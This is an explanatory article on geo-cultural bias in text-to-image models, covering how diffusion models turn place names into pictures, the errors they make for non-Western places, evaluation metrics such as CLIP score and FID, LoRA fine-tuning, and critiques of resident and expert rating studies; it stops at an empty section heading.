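# Cultural bias in AI-generated pictures of non-Western places, and attempts to correct it with data and fine-tuning

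## How a place name becomes a picture, and how the place comes out wrong

Text-to-image models produce a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Well-known ones include OpenAI's DALL·E, Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and the image generator in Google's Gemini. People use them for advertisements, teaching materials, logos and illustrations. *Back to the Communities* (Kiden, Peter and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of around 34 million generated images a day.

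When a prompt names a place outside the West, the picture often contains foreign architecture, details from somewhere else or a cliché of the country. In *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation*, Wan, Subramonian and colleagues (2024) classify such failures as "geo-cultural bias". The term covers models' tendency to over-represent some cultures when the prompt doesn't specify one, and to depict others through harmful stereotypes, such as poverty in pictures of Africa. Of the 36 papers they surveyed, 32 dealt with gender bias and six with geo-cultural bias.

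### From prompt to picture

Some commercial systems start with prompt rewriting, in which a language model expands or changes the user's prompt. Given "a residential street in Addis Ababa", it might add the weather, the building materials and a few passers-by. All later steps use the new text, so a wrong detail added here reaches the picture even if the image model could have drawn the street correctly.

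Next, the text encoder splits the prompt into words or pieces of words and turns each into a list of numbers. These lists guide the drawing.

Most of these models are diffusion models, which make a picture by removing noise from a random start. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced the design behind Stable Diffusion. To save computing power, the system works on a compressed version of the picture. If each side shrinks by a factor of eight, an image of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64 cells. To make a picture, the system fills the grid with random noise. A neural network estimates the noise in the grid, the system removes some of it, and the cycle repeats. A decoder then turns the cleaned grid into pixels.

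The words enter at every cycle, through a calculation known as cross-attention:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

Q comes from the half-finished picture, K and V come from the encoded prompt, and d is the length of the lists that the formula compares. Each part of the picture gets a weight for each word and takes in a mixture of the words' numbers in those proportions. "Addis Ababa" can therefore affect the roofs, the road surface and the plants to different degrees. The number of cycles, or steps, varies a lot. *GeoFidelity-Bench* (Tan, 2026) ran six openly available models with settings from 4 to 50. Newer models such as FLUX.1-schnell and Stable Diffusion 3.5 use a different type of network to remove noise, and some other systems do not use diffusion at all, but text and image play similar roles.

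In this basic design, everything the picture shows of Addis Ababa comes from the model's weights, the numbers set during training. No step uses a map or a photograph of the city.

### What a place name picks up in training

Developers train a diffusion model on pictures with captions, mostly from the web. They add a known amount of noise to a picture, and the network has to predict that noise from the spoiled picture and the caption. Training adjusts the weights to make this error small:

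‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, τ_θ(y))‖²

Here ε is the noise the developers added, z_t is the noisy picture at step t, y is the caption, τ_θ is the text encoder and ε_θ is the network's prediction. Any word that helps the network predict the picture lowers the error. If photographs captioned "Addis Ababa" often contain blue-and-white minibuses, the network predicts more accurately when it associates the name with them. The formula includes no other measure of how accurately the network depicts the city.

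Image models do link place names to particular kinds of scenery. *AI's Blind Spots* (Beneduce, Luca and Lepri, 2025) used two models to generate 150 street views for every US state and state capital, then grouped the places by how similar their pictures were. Neighbours often fell into the same group. With FLUX.1-schnell, for example, Arizona, Nevada, New Mexico and Utah formed one desert group.

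Models may draw a place badly because its name is rare in their training data. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, counted how often 4,029 concepts occur in five large training collections and compared the counts with the performance of models trained on them. Performance rose linearly only as the number of examples grew exponentially, so if going from 100 to 1,000 pictures produces a certain gain, another gain of that size requires going to 10,000. Most concepts have few examples, and those examples can be hard to learn from because many captions are "alt texts", placeholder descriptions that website owners type in and that may not mention what the image shows. For the 24 text-to-image models in the study, however, performance meant how attractive the images were and how well they matched the prompt, and the concepts were nouns of every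 kind. The study didn't check whether buildings matched their locations, so it doesn't show that rarely captioned cities come out badly, though that is plausible.

*How Many Images Does It Take?* (2024) defines the "imitation threshold" as the smallest number of training images a model needs to reproduce a concept recognisably. *Exposing Blindspots* (2025) notes that LAION-5B, a widely used training collection, is dominated by English and geographically uneven, so many places may fall below this threshold.

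Below the threshold, the model still produces a picture. Its training data has a huge number of examples for "residential street" and few for "Addis Ababa", so it fills in the missing detail from the common words and from place names that the encoder treats as similar. Stable Diffusion keeps the encoder frozen while the rest of the system trains (*AI-T2I*, 2026), so the encoder's handling of a place name depends on earlier training with other data.

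The clearest example of this filling-in is American. Beneduce and colleagues found that FLUX.1-schnell gave the small state capitals Frankfort, Montpelier and Pierre European-looking architecture, and that Stable Diffusion 3.5 gave Olympia, in Washington State, ancient Greek-style buildings. These features seem to come from other associations of the names: Frankfurt, Montpellier, a common French first name and the site of the ancient Olympic Games. The researchers don't go that far, and call such places only underrepresented or ambiguous. They stress that the errors were systematic, since the three European-looking capitals fell into the same group.

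### Five errors

Most of the examples below come from *AI's Regimes of Representation* (Qadri, Shelby and colleagues, 2023), a study based on focus groups with 36 people from Pakistan, India and Bangladesh. The participants suggested prompts and then discussed the results from four models of the time. Because those models are now old and each participant judged only four or five prompts, the examples show what the errors look like, but not how common they are today.

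*Foreign architecture* is the most obvious error. Prompts for cities and buildings of the Mughal empire, which ruled much of South Asia and had a distinctive architectural style, produced pictures of buildings that participants described as Ottoman, Gulf or even East Asian.

A picture may also contain *a real local detail in the wrong place or period*. Prompts about Bangladesh returned images with Hindi writing, which belongs in neighboring India, instead of Bengali. Outsiders are unlikely to notice this kind of error and may even take the detail as a sign of accuracy.

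The prompt "People spending their day in Peshawar" produced a stereotype of poverty or antiquity. One Pakistani participant had hoped for the city's markets, frescoes and old woodwork, but said, "What I received was a dusty street with a few rickshaws." Another complained that pictures of Pakistani cities showed old-style open markets and no modern, upscale ones, and a third felt that the pictures looked fifty years out of date. Peshawar does have dusty streets, so no single picture of one is false, but the pictures mislead because they show little else.

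When the prompt names no country, the picture often looks Western. For example, "A photo of a house of worship" produced churches that looked American.

*Flattening* reduces a varied place to a few repeated visual features. Pictures generated from prompts for "Indian houses of worship" mostly left out the country's religious variety, although India has large Muslim, Christian and Buddhist minorities. Western countries are flattened too. In the experiment by Beneduce and colleagues, the prompt "USA" produced a dense modern metropolis, even though the same models could generate deserts and mountain towns when the prompt named a state that has them.

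One image can combine several of these errors, and correcting one may introduce another. For example, adding "in Pakistan" to the prompt removes the American church but may introduce the dusty street.

### Why a good-looking picture can score well and be wrong

Developers commonly check generated pictures for realism and for agreement with the prompt. If the prompt were "a residential street in Addis Ababa", a sharp, well-lit photograph of a street in Nairobi would pass the first check and probably do well on the second, since it shows a residential street in an East African capital. A place name specifies almost nothing about how the picture should look. Testing geographic fidelity, or likeness to the real place, therefore requires photographs of the place or people who know it.

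Many automatic measures start from embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes for an image or a text, in such a way that similar items get similar lists. Cosine similarity compares two of them by direction:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The cosine similarity of the short lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) is 24/25, or 0.96. A value of 1 means that two lists point in the same direction, while (3, 4) and (−4, 3) score 0 because they point at right angles. Which images score as similar depends on the network. DINOv2, which several studies of places use, learned from images without captions and responds to layout, texture, vegetation and built form.

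CLIP was trained on images paired with their captions, so it can represent a picture and a sentence as vectors in the same space. The CLIP score is the cosine similarity between the two vectors, which some studies multiply by a constant. It is easy to compute and very common, but close to useless for judging locations. Tan tested whether the score could predict which sets of pictures looked more like the street in the prompt than like other candidate streets. The result was 0.508, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

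CLIP can also give higher scores to more stereotyped pictures. *Culture in Action* (Malakouti, Gong and Kovashka, 2025) studied pictures of social activities in 16 countries and found that scores of this type rose as stereotypes became more exaggerated, while human ratings fell. For example, when the activity was "elephant ant man", an Indonesian hand game like rock-paper-scissors, a picture with actual elephants in it scored higher. The finding concerns activities, but a model that adds domes and palm trees to every Middle Eastern street could score higher in the same way. CLIP also learned from web images, so it may share the blind spots of the models it is used to grade.

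Other measures compare whole sets of pictures, such as 150 generated streets and 150 photographs. The Fréchet inception distance, or FID, summarises each set by the average of its embeddings (μ) and by their spread (Σ, the covariance matrix):

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Tr is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. The first term grows when the typical pictures differ, and the second grows when the sets differ in how much or in what ways their pictures vary. A lower distance means the sets are more alike. Beneduce and colleagues used this formula to measure the flattening of the United States. FLUX.1-schnell's pictures for "USA" lay at a distance of 332 from its pictures for New Jersey and 2,595 from those for Hawaii. These values aren't comparable with FIDs from elsewhere, because they use embeddings from DINOv2, whereas the original FID uses an older network named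 Inception. The estimate of the spread also becomes unreliable with small sets, such as the 150 pictures per place used here.

The kernel inception distance (KID) works better with few images. It is a form of maximum mean discrepancy, which adds the average similarity between pictures within the first set to the average within the second, then subtracts twice the average similarity between the two sets. The result is close to zero if both sets come from the same source. KID measures similarity by applying a polynomial formula to the pictures' Inception embeddings.

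Both distances are only as reliable as the reference photographs. A model that matches a collection of tourist pictures will get a low distance, even though its images show the city as tourists photograph it.

### Fine-tuning and LoRA

A developer can correct a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as a few hundred well-captioned photographs from one country. Full fine-tuning updates every weight, which takes a lot of memory and produces a complete new copy of the model for each country.

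Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is the cheap alternative. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed it for language models, and developers of image models soon took it over. A model's weights sit in large tables, or matrices. LoRA leaves each original matrix W₀ untouched and adds the product of two thin ones:

W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has 768 rows and 768 columns, it contains 768 × 768 = 589,824 numbers, and full fine-tuning may change them all. With a rank of 4, B has 768 rows and 4 columns, and A has 4 rows and 768 columns. Together they hold 2 × 768 × 4 = 6,144 numbers, about one per cent of the original. B starts as all zeros, so the model's behaviour is unchanged until training changes B. After training, the developer can merge the addition into W₀ or keep it as a small separate file, with one for each country if needed. For the language model GPT-3, Hu and colleagues reduced the storage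 needed for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

The saving depends on the needed change being simple enough to fit into so few numbers. Hu and colleagues do not expect a small rank to work for every task. They write that retraining the whole model could certainly do better if the new task were in a different language from the original training data. It is an open question whether an unfamiliar building tradition is more like a new task in the same language or a new language. The answer probably depends on how much of that tradition the model saw in its original training.

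### "Non-Western", and countries as stand-ins for cultures

"Non-Western" roughly means everywhere outside Western Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand, but studies draw the line differently. Malakouti and colleagues follow a United Nations division, with the United States, Spain, Italy, Germany and France in the Global North and eleven countries, including Iran and Brazil, in the Global South. This division puts Mexico in the South even though it is in North America, and it would put Japan in the North, though few people would call Japan Western.

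The label also suggests that the West is uniform and the rest of the world varied, or the reverse. In *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs*, Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) argue that the West has as many different cultural groups as anywhere else. They call the usual comparison sociologically problematic, but accept it as useful in practice for showing that models represent non-Western practices poorly. They surveyed more than 90 papers on language models and found that none explicitly defined culture. Most used a region, a language or both as a stand-in.

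Kiden and colleagues reviewed 27 studies, most of them on image models, and found that these too most often used demographic stand-ins for culture, such as nationality. Four of the studies used landmarks as a marker of culture, and the review has no separate category for ordinary houses and streets. Countries are convenient stand-ins because a country's name fits into a prompt and researchers can recruit raters by nationality. *CultureMINE* (Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of over 375 papers on language technology, describes a trade-off in which coarse stand-ins bring scale and convenience but lose depth and precision.

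Country is a less bad stand-in for culture for buildings than for values or manners, because a house stands in one country, under its climate and building rules. But a single score for India still averages over regions as different as Kerala and Ladakh, and Mughal architecture is shared by Pakistan, India and Bangladesh. Citizens of a large country also aren't necessarily experts on all its regions, which matters when a study asks residents to judge the pictures.

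## Residents of 27 countries rate generated houses and cities

The most direct way to check whether a picture looks like a country is to ask people who live there. In *Inspecting the Geographical Representativeness of Images from Text-to-Image Models*, Basu, Babu and Pruthi (2023) did this with 540 participants in 27 countries, about 20 per country, using pictures from DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion 1.4.

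The researchers chose ten nouns that are common in image captions: city, house, road, park, kitchen, beach, festival, wedding, dress and flag. For each noun they wrote one prompt without a country, such as "high definition image of a house", and one with a country, such as "high definition image of a typical house in Japan". Each participant saw 80 pictures, two for every combination of noun, model and prompt, and rated how well each one reflected the houses, roads or weddings in their own surroundings, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("to a great extent"). The researchers used four trick questions, such as one about apples shown with a picture of mangoes, to exclude people who weren't paying attention.

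### The default picture

When the prompt didn't name a country, the mean rating was 2.39, and the average was below 3 in 25 of the 27 countries. The exceptions were the United States (3.35) and India (3.24).

In Basu and colleagues' only separate result for buildings, Americans and Canadians rated DALL·E 2's default houses 3.95 on average, while participants from the other countries rated them 2.09. Across all ten nouns, the two groups' averages for DALL·E 2 were about 2.99 and 2.29, so its default houses were a good deal more North American than its default pictures in general. However, each participant saw only two of these houses, which is very little to judge a model by. The researchers give no separate averages for cities or roads, but anyone could calculate them from the individual ratings they published.

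### Naming the country

Adding the country's name raised the mean to 3.49, and the rating rose in every country. DALL·E 2 gained 1.44 points (from 2.34 to 3.78) and Stable Diffusion 0.75 (from 2.44 to 3.19). These are some of the country averages over both models:

| Participants from | No country named | Country named | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3.35 | 3.54 | 0.19 |
| India | 3.24 | 3.74 | 0.50 |
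| South Africa | 2.74 | 3.25 | 0.51 |
| Brazil | 2.69 | 3.70 | 1.01 |
| United Kingdom | 2.65 | 3.82 | 1.17 |
| Mexico | 2.59 | 3.83 | 1.24 |
| Chile | 2.15 | 3.12 | 0.97 |
| South Korea | 2.10 | 3.49 | 1.39 |
| Finland | 2.03 | 3.62 | 1.59 |
| Japan | 1.95 | 3.55 | 1.60 |
| Greece | 1.94 | 3.43 | 1.49 |

The United States gained least from having the country named, presumably because the default pictures already looked American. With countries named, Mexico ranked first and the United States twelfth. Most countries' averages have a margin of error of ±0.3 to 0.5 points, so small differences in rank aren't reliable.

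The rise of 1.10 points probably overstates the improvement for buildings, because one of the ten nouns is "flag". Once the prompt names a country, there is only one correct flag to draw, while a typical house is much harder to define. Some of the gain may also be due to realism, since participants rated pictures from prompts with a country name as more realistic on average. But realism can't explain all of the gain, because participants rated DALL·E 2's default pictures as clearly more realistic than Stable Diffusion's (3.73 against 3.09), yet no closer to their own surroundings.

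It's also hard to say how good 3.49 is, because the survey included no real photographs of each country's houses and streets for comparison. The question was about the participant's own surroundings, so a picture could be correct for the country and still get a low rating. For example, a Greek participant who lives in a modern flat in Athens might give a real photograph of an island village a 2.

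Basu and colleagues tried two ways to replace such surveys with an automatic measure, and neither worked. They used CLIP scores to pick which of two pictures better reflected a country, but the scores matched the participants' preferences 52.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The scores could usually detect that a prompt had named a country, but not how well the model had drawn it. They also tried to predict the ratings of Stable Diffusion's pictures from those of similar-looking DALL·E 2 pictures, but the errors were larger than if they had guessed 3 every time. Each new model therefore needs new raters, which helps explain why there is no continuous record of how these ratings have changed.

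### Is it the West against the rest?

The ratings don't fit this reading. India came second, while Greece (1.94) and Finland (2.03) were near the bottom with Japan (1.95). The nine Western European countries in the survey, counting Greece and Finland, averaged 2.33 for default pictures. The eight from Asia, Africa and Latin America averaged 2.45, or 2.34 without India. Basu and colleagues compared a group of rich Western countries with all the others and found no statistically significant difference. The correlation between a country's default rating and its income per head was −0.03, practically zero. The default picture in this sample was American, and participants from South Africa and Brazil rated it slightly higher than those from any European country did.

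Population was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.64. The researchers suggest that the training data may contain many pictures from people in populous countries. That is plausible, but the correlation probably depends heavily on India and the United States, which have the survey's two largest populations and two highest ratings. Japan, with more than 120 million people, has the second-lowest rating. Indian participants may also have rated more generously, which the survey can't rule out.

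The choice of countries is a more serious limitation, though the researchers had little control over it. They looked for participants in 88 countries through two online platforms, Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific, and found enough in only 27. Kenya supplied three people, Nigeria, Bangladesh and Indonesia two each, and Pakistan one. Nobody responded from Egypt, Ethiopia, Morocco or Vietnam. South Africa was the only African country in the results. The survey provides almost no information about the places people most often describe as misdrawn, and its finding of no link with income applies to mostly rich and middle-income countries. Basu and colleagues think the pattern might change if more developing countries were included.

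*GeoDiv* (2026), a later project, covers some of the gaps by having AI models describe the pictures and using human studies as a check. It analysed 160,000 pictures of ten everyday subjects, including houses, in 16 countries, generated by three versions of Stable Diffusion and by FLUX.1-dev. Pictures of India, Nigeria and Colombia consistently looked poorer and more worn than those of the United States, the United Kingdom or Japan. Stable Diffusion 3.5 made 99% of Egyptian houses stone, although brick and concrete are the usual materials in Egyptian cities today. The result for India qualifies its high ratings in 2023, because a resident may recognise a run-down street as similar to one nearby even if the model misrepresents India by drawing nearly every street that way.

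### Newer models and the same default

*Exposing Blindspots*, from 2025, covers Kenya and Nigeria, two of the African countries missing from the survey, as well as China, India, South Korea and the United States. The researchers compared pictures of these six countries from five openly available models: Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, FLUX.1-schnell, HiDream-I1-Dev, Qwen-Image and NextStep-1-Large. The prompts covered 36 subjects in eight categories. The architecture category consisted of houses and landmarks, and the landscape category included cities. Each subject had three versions, such as "Traditional house in Kenya", "Modern house in Kenya" and "House in Kenya". The researchers also generated pictures without naming a country.

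They didn't ask people how well the default pictures matched each country. Instead, they computed a CLIP embedding for every picture and sorted each model's pictures into groups of similar ones. They then described each country by the share of its pictures in each group. If 60% of a country's pictures fall into one group and 40% into another, its list is (0.6, 0.4). For two countries with lists p and q, the closeness is

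h = 2 · cos(p, q) · (1 − JSD(p, q)) / (cos(p, q) + 1 − JSD(p, q))

where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero if the lists are identical and grows as they differ. A closeness of 1 means that both countries' pictures are spread over the groups in the same way.

The closest pair was the United States and the prompts without a country, averaging 0.892 across the five models. China and South Korea followed at 0.888, then Kenya and Nigeria at 0.864. The margins of error overlap, so the order of the three pairs is uncertain, but the pattern was much the same in all five models. An early version of *Exposing Blindspots* described the default as typical of the "Global North". The published version calls it "U.S.-like", which is the better description because the United States is the only Western country among the six. That description also fits the low ratings from Europe in 2023.

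The other two pairs suggest that the models blur the differences between countries in the same region, even when the prompt names the country. This is hard to excuse for Kenya and Nigeria, which lie on opposite sides of Africa and differ in climate and building traditions. The researchers' examples include safari scenery in pictures of Nigeria. However, it is unclear how high these numbers should be, because the study has no matching set of photographs. Real pictures of China and South Korea might also be fairly close on such a coarse measure, which covers food, clothes and people as well as buildings.

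Pictures of India were often the closest to those of the United States and to the default pictures. India also received a high rating in the survey, which used almost entirely different methods. The researchers interpret the closeness as "partial assimilation", meaning that pictures of India have taken on American features. But the measure is symmetrical, so the closeness could equally mean that the default pictures have Indian features.

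The study's result for architecture concerns period. For each category the researchers calculated a typical "traditional" embedding and a typical "modern" one, and scored every picture x by the difference:

s = cos(x, μ_trad) − cos(x, μ_mod)

A negative score means that the picture is closer to the modern type. The averages for the default pictures were between −0.04 and −0.08, depending on the model, and those for the United States were between −0.05 and −0.10. The averages for the other five countries were between −0.03 and 0.04, and only Kenya's 0.04 in FLUX.1-schnell differed reliably from zero. Houses and landmarks generally looked traditional for most countries, but often looked modern for the United States and for prompts without a country. The Pakistani participants in the study by Qadri and colleagues, described above, had similarly complained that models drew their cities as old-fashioned.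 However, the researchers report no score for whether the houses or landmarks were correct, and a traditional-looking landmark may simply be an old building.

Both studies found an American default, the later one in models released two or three years after DALL·E 2. But they can't show whether the default has become more or less American, because the first measured people's opinions and the second measured distances between pictures. Only India, South Korea and the United States appear in both.

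In the second study, seventeen experts rated pictures of their own country from 1 to 5 as part of a test of image editing. Each country had three experts, except India, which had two. Their ratings of the unedited pictures, worked out from the published changes, average about 4.0 for the United States and 3.0 for India. In 2023, with the country named, the figures were 3.54 for the United States and 3.74 for India. This difference doesn't show that models have become worse at drawing India, because the later figures average image quality with cultural accuracy, include subjects such as food and celebrities, and depend on only two Indian raters.

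### Editing a picture to fit a country

If a model draws the wrong kind of house, the user can give the picture to an image editor, a related type of model that changes a picture according to an instruction. To test whether this helps, the researchers started from each model's own pictures and applied an instruction such as "Change the image to represent traditional house in Kenya" five times in a row, each time to the previous result. The experts saw the original and the pictures after one, three and five edits side by side. They rated image quality and cultural representation, and the researchers averaged the two ratings.

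The table shows the changes after five edits with Qwen-Image-Edit, across all eight categories. The CLIP score went up for every country while the experts' ratings fell.

| Country | Change in CLIP score | Change in expert rating | Final expert rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | +2.0% | −64.0% | 1.27 |
| India | +3.0% | −19.1% | 2.33 |
| Kenya | +2.7% | −19.9% | 2.45 |
| South Korea | +3.1% | −61.1% | 1.35 |
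| Nigeria | +5.1% | −66.1% | 1.14 |
| United States | +3.7% | −62.2% | 1.30 |

American pictures lost about as much as Nigerian and Chinese ones, so repeated editing doesn't damage only pictures of non-Western places. The smaller losses for India and Kenya may reflect more lenient raters, since each country had only two or three. The final ratings averaged 1.14 on a scale that starts at 1, so neither quality nor cultural representation can have scored above 1.28. With both scores this low, the experiment can't separate the loss of cultural accuracy from the general damage to the pictures.

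Stable Diffusion 3.5 was the exception, with an average loss of about 3%. The researchers recommend it for work that needs consistent cultural accuracy, but it changed the pictures the least of all the models, so it may have kept its ratings because it did little of what the instruction asked. In another inconsistency, the researchers write in one passage that its ratings for South Korea and the United States dropped to nearly 1, but their table lists 3.02 and 3.54.

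The pictures get worse because these editors generally compress the whole picture and generate a new version of it, even when only one part needs to change. Compressing and restoring a picture introduces small errors, which build up over repeated edits, according to *Why Do DiT Editors Drift?* (2026). *Agent Banana* (2026) also describes how parts of the picture that should stay the same gradually take on the textures and style that the model prefers. Suppose the first picture shows a house in northern Nigeria with patterns moulded into its plaster. The first edit may smooth the patterns a little. The next edit starts from the smoothed version, with no access to the original, and may replace the patterns with a more common decoration. *FLUX.1 Kontext* (2025), by the developers of one of the editors in the experiment, acknowledges the general problem that objects lose defining features with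 each edit.

The CLIP score doesn't fall when moulded plaster disappears, because the prompt "traditional house in Nigeria" doesn't mention it. Each edit can also add something that matches the prompt. Exaggeration can raise the score, as Malakouti and colleagues found for social activities. Measuring how much the picture changes is also misleading. The experts liked the results less and less even as the changes between edits became much smaller, which could be mistaken for progress towards a good answer.

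An automatic score for visual appeal, however, did fall, from a little over 4 to about 3, and it tracked the experts' ratings more closely than the CLIP score did, with a correlation of 0.78 against 0.42. This supports the suspicion that much of what the experts disliked was visible damage.

The researchers also built a measure in which a language model writes yes-or-no questions from Wikipedia articles about the culture and a second model answers them by looking at the picture. They report that its choice of the best of the four pictures matched the experts' 73.8% of the time, and its choice of the worst 83.7%, compared with 25% for guessing. Their breakdown by country and model gives much lower averages, about 48% and 67%, and they don't explain the difference. In both sets of figures, the measure is better at identifying the worst picture than the best.

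Repeating the same instruction five times is a stress test, and the largest losses often came between the first and third edits. The researchers advise stopping early. In *ConserveEdit* (November 2026), Jiang, Luo and colleagues found that Qwen-Image-Edit still repaints a scene when used in a loop. To reduce this drift, their method limits each edit to a marked region, leaving everything outside it identical to the original, and accepts the edit only if it passes separate tests for progress, drift and quality. With a marked region but no tests, the editor still altered a face or text that it should have left alone in 48% of edits. The full method reduced this to 2%, but only 53% of edits succeeded within the limits.

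An image editor can preserve the original picture and still make the wrong changes, and another experiment in *Exposing Blindspots* suggests that this happens often. The researchers asked two editing models to transform pictures into the style of another country, with instructions like "Transform this image into the Nigerian style." The models kept the layout but changed local architecture and signs too little or made them worse. Qwen-Image-Edit often changed the colours or added national symbols instead. Pictures edited for the United States still looked like photographs, while those for other countries often looked like drawings or paintings. The researchers judged the pictures by eye and reported no success rate. They had earlier tried adding details about period and context to the instructions, which made little difference.

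## Landmarks of ten countries, and who judges whether they are right

A landmark has one correct appearance, unlike a typical house, so anyone can check a generated picture of it against photographs. Kannen and colleagues built CUBE (2024), an early test with about 1,000 landmarks, dishes and works of art from eight countries. They asked people how realistic the pictures looked and how well they represented a culture, and measured how varied each model's pictures were.

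*Diffusion Models Through a Global Lens* (2025), by Bayramli, Suleymanzade and colleagues, compares generated pictures with real photographs. Their test, CultDiff, has 50 landmarks, 50 items of clothing and 50 dishes for each of ten countries. The researchers took the landmarks from Wikipedia, heritage websites and travel platforms, and put each name into a simple prompt, such as "A panoramic view of the Empire State Building in the United States, realistic". They had also tried longer prompts written by GPT-4, but these sometimes added invented details that made the pictures less accurate. They generated the pictures with three openly available models from 2023 and 2024: Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and FLUX.1-dev.

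Three people from each country then answered a survey about their own country. For each landmark, they saw three photographs from Bing's image search and one generated picture. They rated from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("completely") how similar the generated picture was to the photographs overall, in shape, in materials and textures, and in background or surroundings. They also judged how well the picture matched its description and how realistic it looked.

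Separate questions make sense for buildings. A picture of the Flame Towers in Baku, for example, could have the right curved outline but the wrong material, or show the right towers in the wrong city. But the researchers publish rankings only for overall similarity and shape, so it's unclear whether the models had more trouble with materials or with surroundings.

### The ranking for architecture

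Bayramli and colleagues conclude that the models know "high-resource" countries better than "low-resource" ones such as Ethiopia, Azerbaijan and Indonesia. Their first group consists of rich Western countries and Asian powers like China and South Korea. The second consists of countries whose main languages have few digital resources. These are the ranks for the overall similarity of landmarks, where 1 is the best:

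| Country | Stable Diffusion XL | Stable Diffusion 3 | FLUX.1-dev |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| United Kingdom | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Mexico | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| United States | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Ethiopia | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Spain | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| Azerbaijan | 7 | 1 | 6 |
| Pakistan | 8 | 10 | 9 |
| Indonesia | 9 | 7 | 8 |
| China | 10 | 8 | 7 |

The rankings partly fit the conclusion. South Korea and the United Kingdom are in the top four for all three models, and Indonesia and Pakistan are in the bottom four. But China is also in the bottom four for all three, and Spain comes last for FLUX.1-dev. Ethiopia is fifth for every model. Azerbaijan comes first for Stable Diffusion 3, and its average rank across the three models is the same as that of the United States.

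The ranking for shape is a little closer to what the researchers describe, with the United States first for two of the models and Indonesia last for all three. But Ethiopia is fifth or sixth and Spain ninth for two models. The conclusion fits clothing and food better, since Ethiopia ranks between eighth and tenth in all six of those rankings for overall similarity, but those results don't support it for buildings.

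Ranks also don't show how far apart the countries' scores are. For FLUX.1-dev, Azerbaijan's landmarks had the lowest average for matching the description, 2.28 out of 5, but came sixth for similarity to the photographs. The description contains little more than the landmark's name and country, so the two ratings measure almost the same thing. Such a large difference in rank suggests that many countries have similar scores, that the ratings are noisy, or both.

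A country's rank for any one model depends on only about 50 ratings by three people, because each rater saw one generated picture per landmark, from a randomly chosen model.

### Strict raters or poor pictures

Spain's low rank could mean that the models draw Spanish landmarks badly or that the three Spanish raters were strict. The survey can't separate these explanations because nobody rated pictures of a country other than their own. The researchers also recruited the raters from Azerbaijan, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Korea through college communities, but found the other five groups on the online platform Prolific. College acquaintances may well rate more kindly or more carefully than strangers on a platform.

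The clothing and food rankings provide a partial check that Bayramli and colleagues don't use. The same three people rated all of a country's pictures, so strict raters should lower its rankings in all three categories. China fits this pattern, ranking between seventh and tenth in all nine rankings for overall similarity. Pakistan's landmarks rank between eighth and tenth, but its clothing and food are always in the top four, so its raters evidently weren't strict about everything. This makes it more likely that the models do have trouble with Pakistani landmarks. South Korea shows the reverse, with landmarks in the top three and food in the bottom three.

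This check is rough because the same person may judge buildings more strictly than food. One country's list of 50 landmarks may also be harder than another's because it includes more obscure buildings. A better survey would have all the raters judge some of the same pictures, or mix in real photographs without telling them which are real.

The raters didn't agree much within countries either. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa:

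κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the share of cases in which two raters give the same score, and Pₑ is the share expected by chance. Kappa is 1 when the raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would predict. It ranged from 0.07 for the United States to 0.17 for South Korea. If chance alone would produce agreement in 30% of cases, a kappa of 0.10 means that the raters agreed in 37%.

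This probably understates how much the raters agreed. This form of kappa treats a 4 and a 5 as just as far apart as a 1 and a 5. The raters may also have been looking at different pictures. The number of image pairs in the researchers' test data implies that all three models' pictures of each landmark were scored. Since each of the three raters saw only one of the three pictures, most pictures can have had only one rating. But a single rating per picture is a poor basis for ranking countries.

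### A similarity measure trained on the ratings

Surveys are slow and expensive, so the researchers used their ratings to train an automatic measure, CultDiff-S. It's a neural network that turns pictures into embeddings, and its score for two pictures is the cosine similarity between them. During training, two photographs of the same landmark counted as a match and photographs of different landmarks as a mismatch. A generated picture counted as a match for the photographs if its similarity ratings averaged at least 3, and otherwise as a mismatch. Training made the following quantity small:

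L = (1/N) Σ wᵢ [yᵢ dᵢ² + (1 − yᵢ) max(0, m − dᵢ)²]

For each pair i, d is the distance between the two embeddings, and y is 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch. The first term pulls matching pictures together, and the second pushes mismatched ones at least a distance m apart.

The weight w is 1 for pairs of photographs. For a generated picture, it is the human score rescaled to between 0 and 1, which is an odd choice. This makes sense for matches, where a high score means a clear match. But for mismatches, the worst pictures should have the most influence, and their low scores give them the least. If the rescaling turns a score of 1 into 0, the network learns nothing from the pictures that the raters considered complete failures.

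The researchers tested CultDiff-S on landmarks, clothes and dishes it hadn't seen in training. Its scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.18 with the human ratings. This compares two rankings and is 1 if the order is identical and 0 if there is no relation. For three older measures, the correlations were 0.05 for SSIM (which compares the structure of two images), −0.11 for FID and −0.14 for LPIPS (which compares features from a neural network).

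Bayramli and colleagues call CultDiff-S's correlation with human ratings notably higher than those of FID and LPIPS. But FID and LPIPS measure how different two pictures are, so higher scores should go with lower human ratings, and their correlations should be negative. Ignoring the signs, the fair comparison is 0.18 for CultDiff-S against 0.14 and 0.11 for the other two. FID also isn't designed for comparing single pictures. CultDiff-S is at best a small improvement, and far too weak to replace raters. Noisy ratings may be part of the reason, since no measure can closely match ratings that would change with a different rater.

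### Telling the model more about a little-known building

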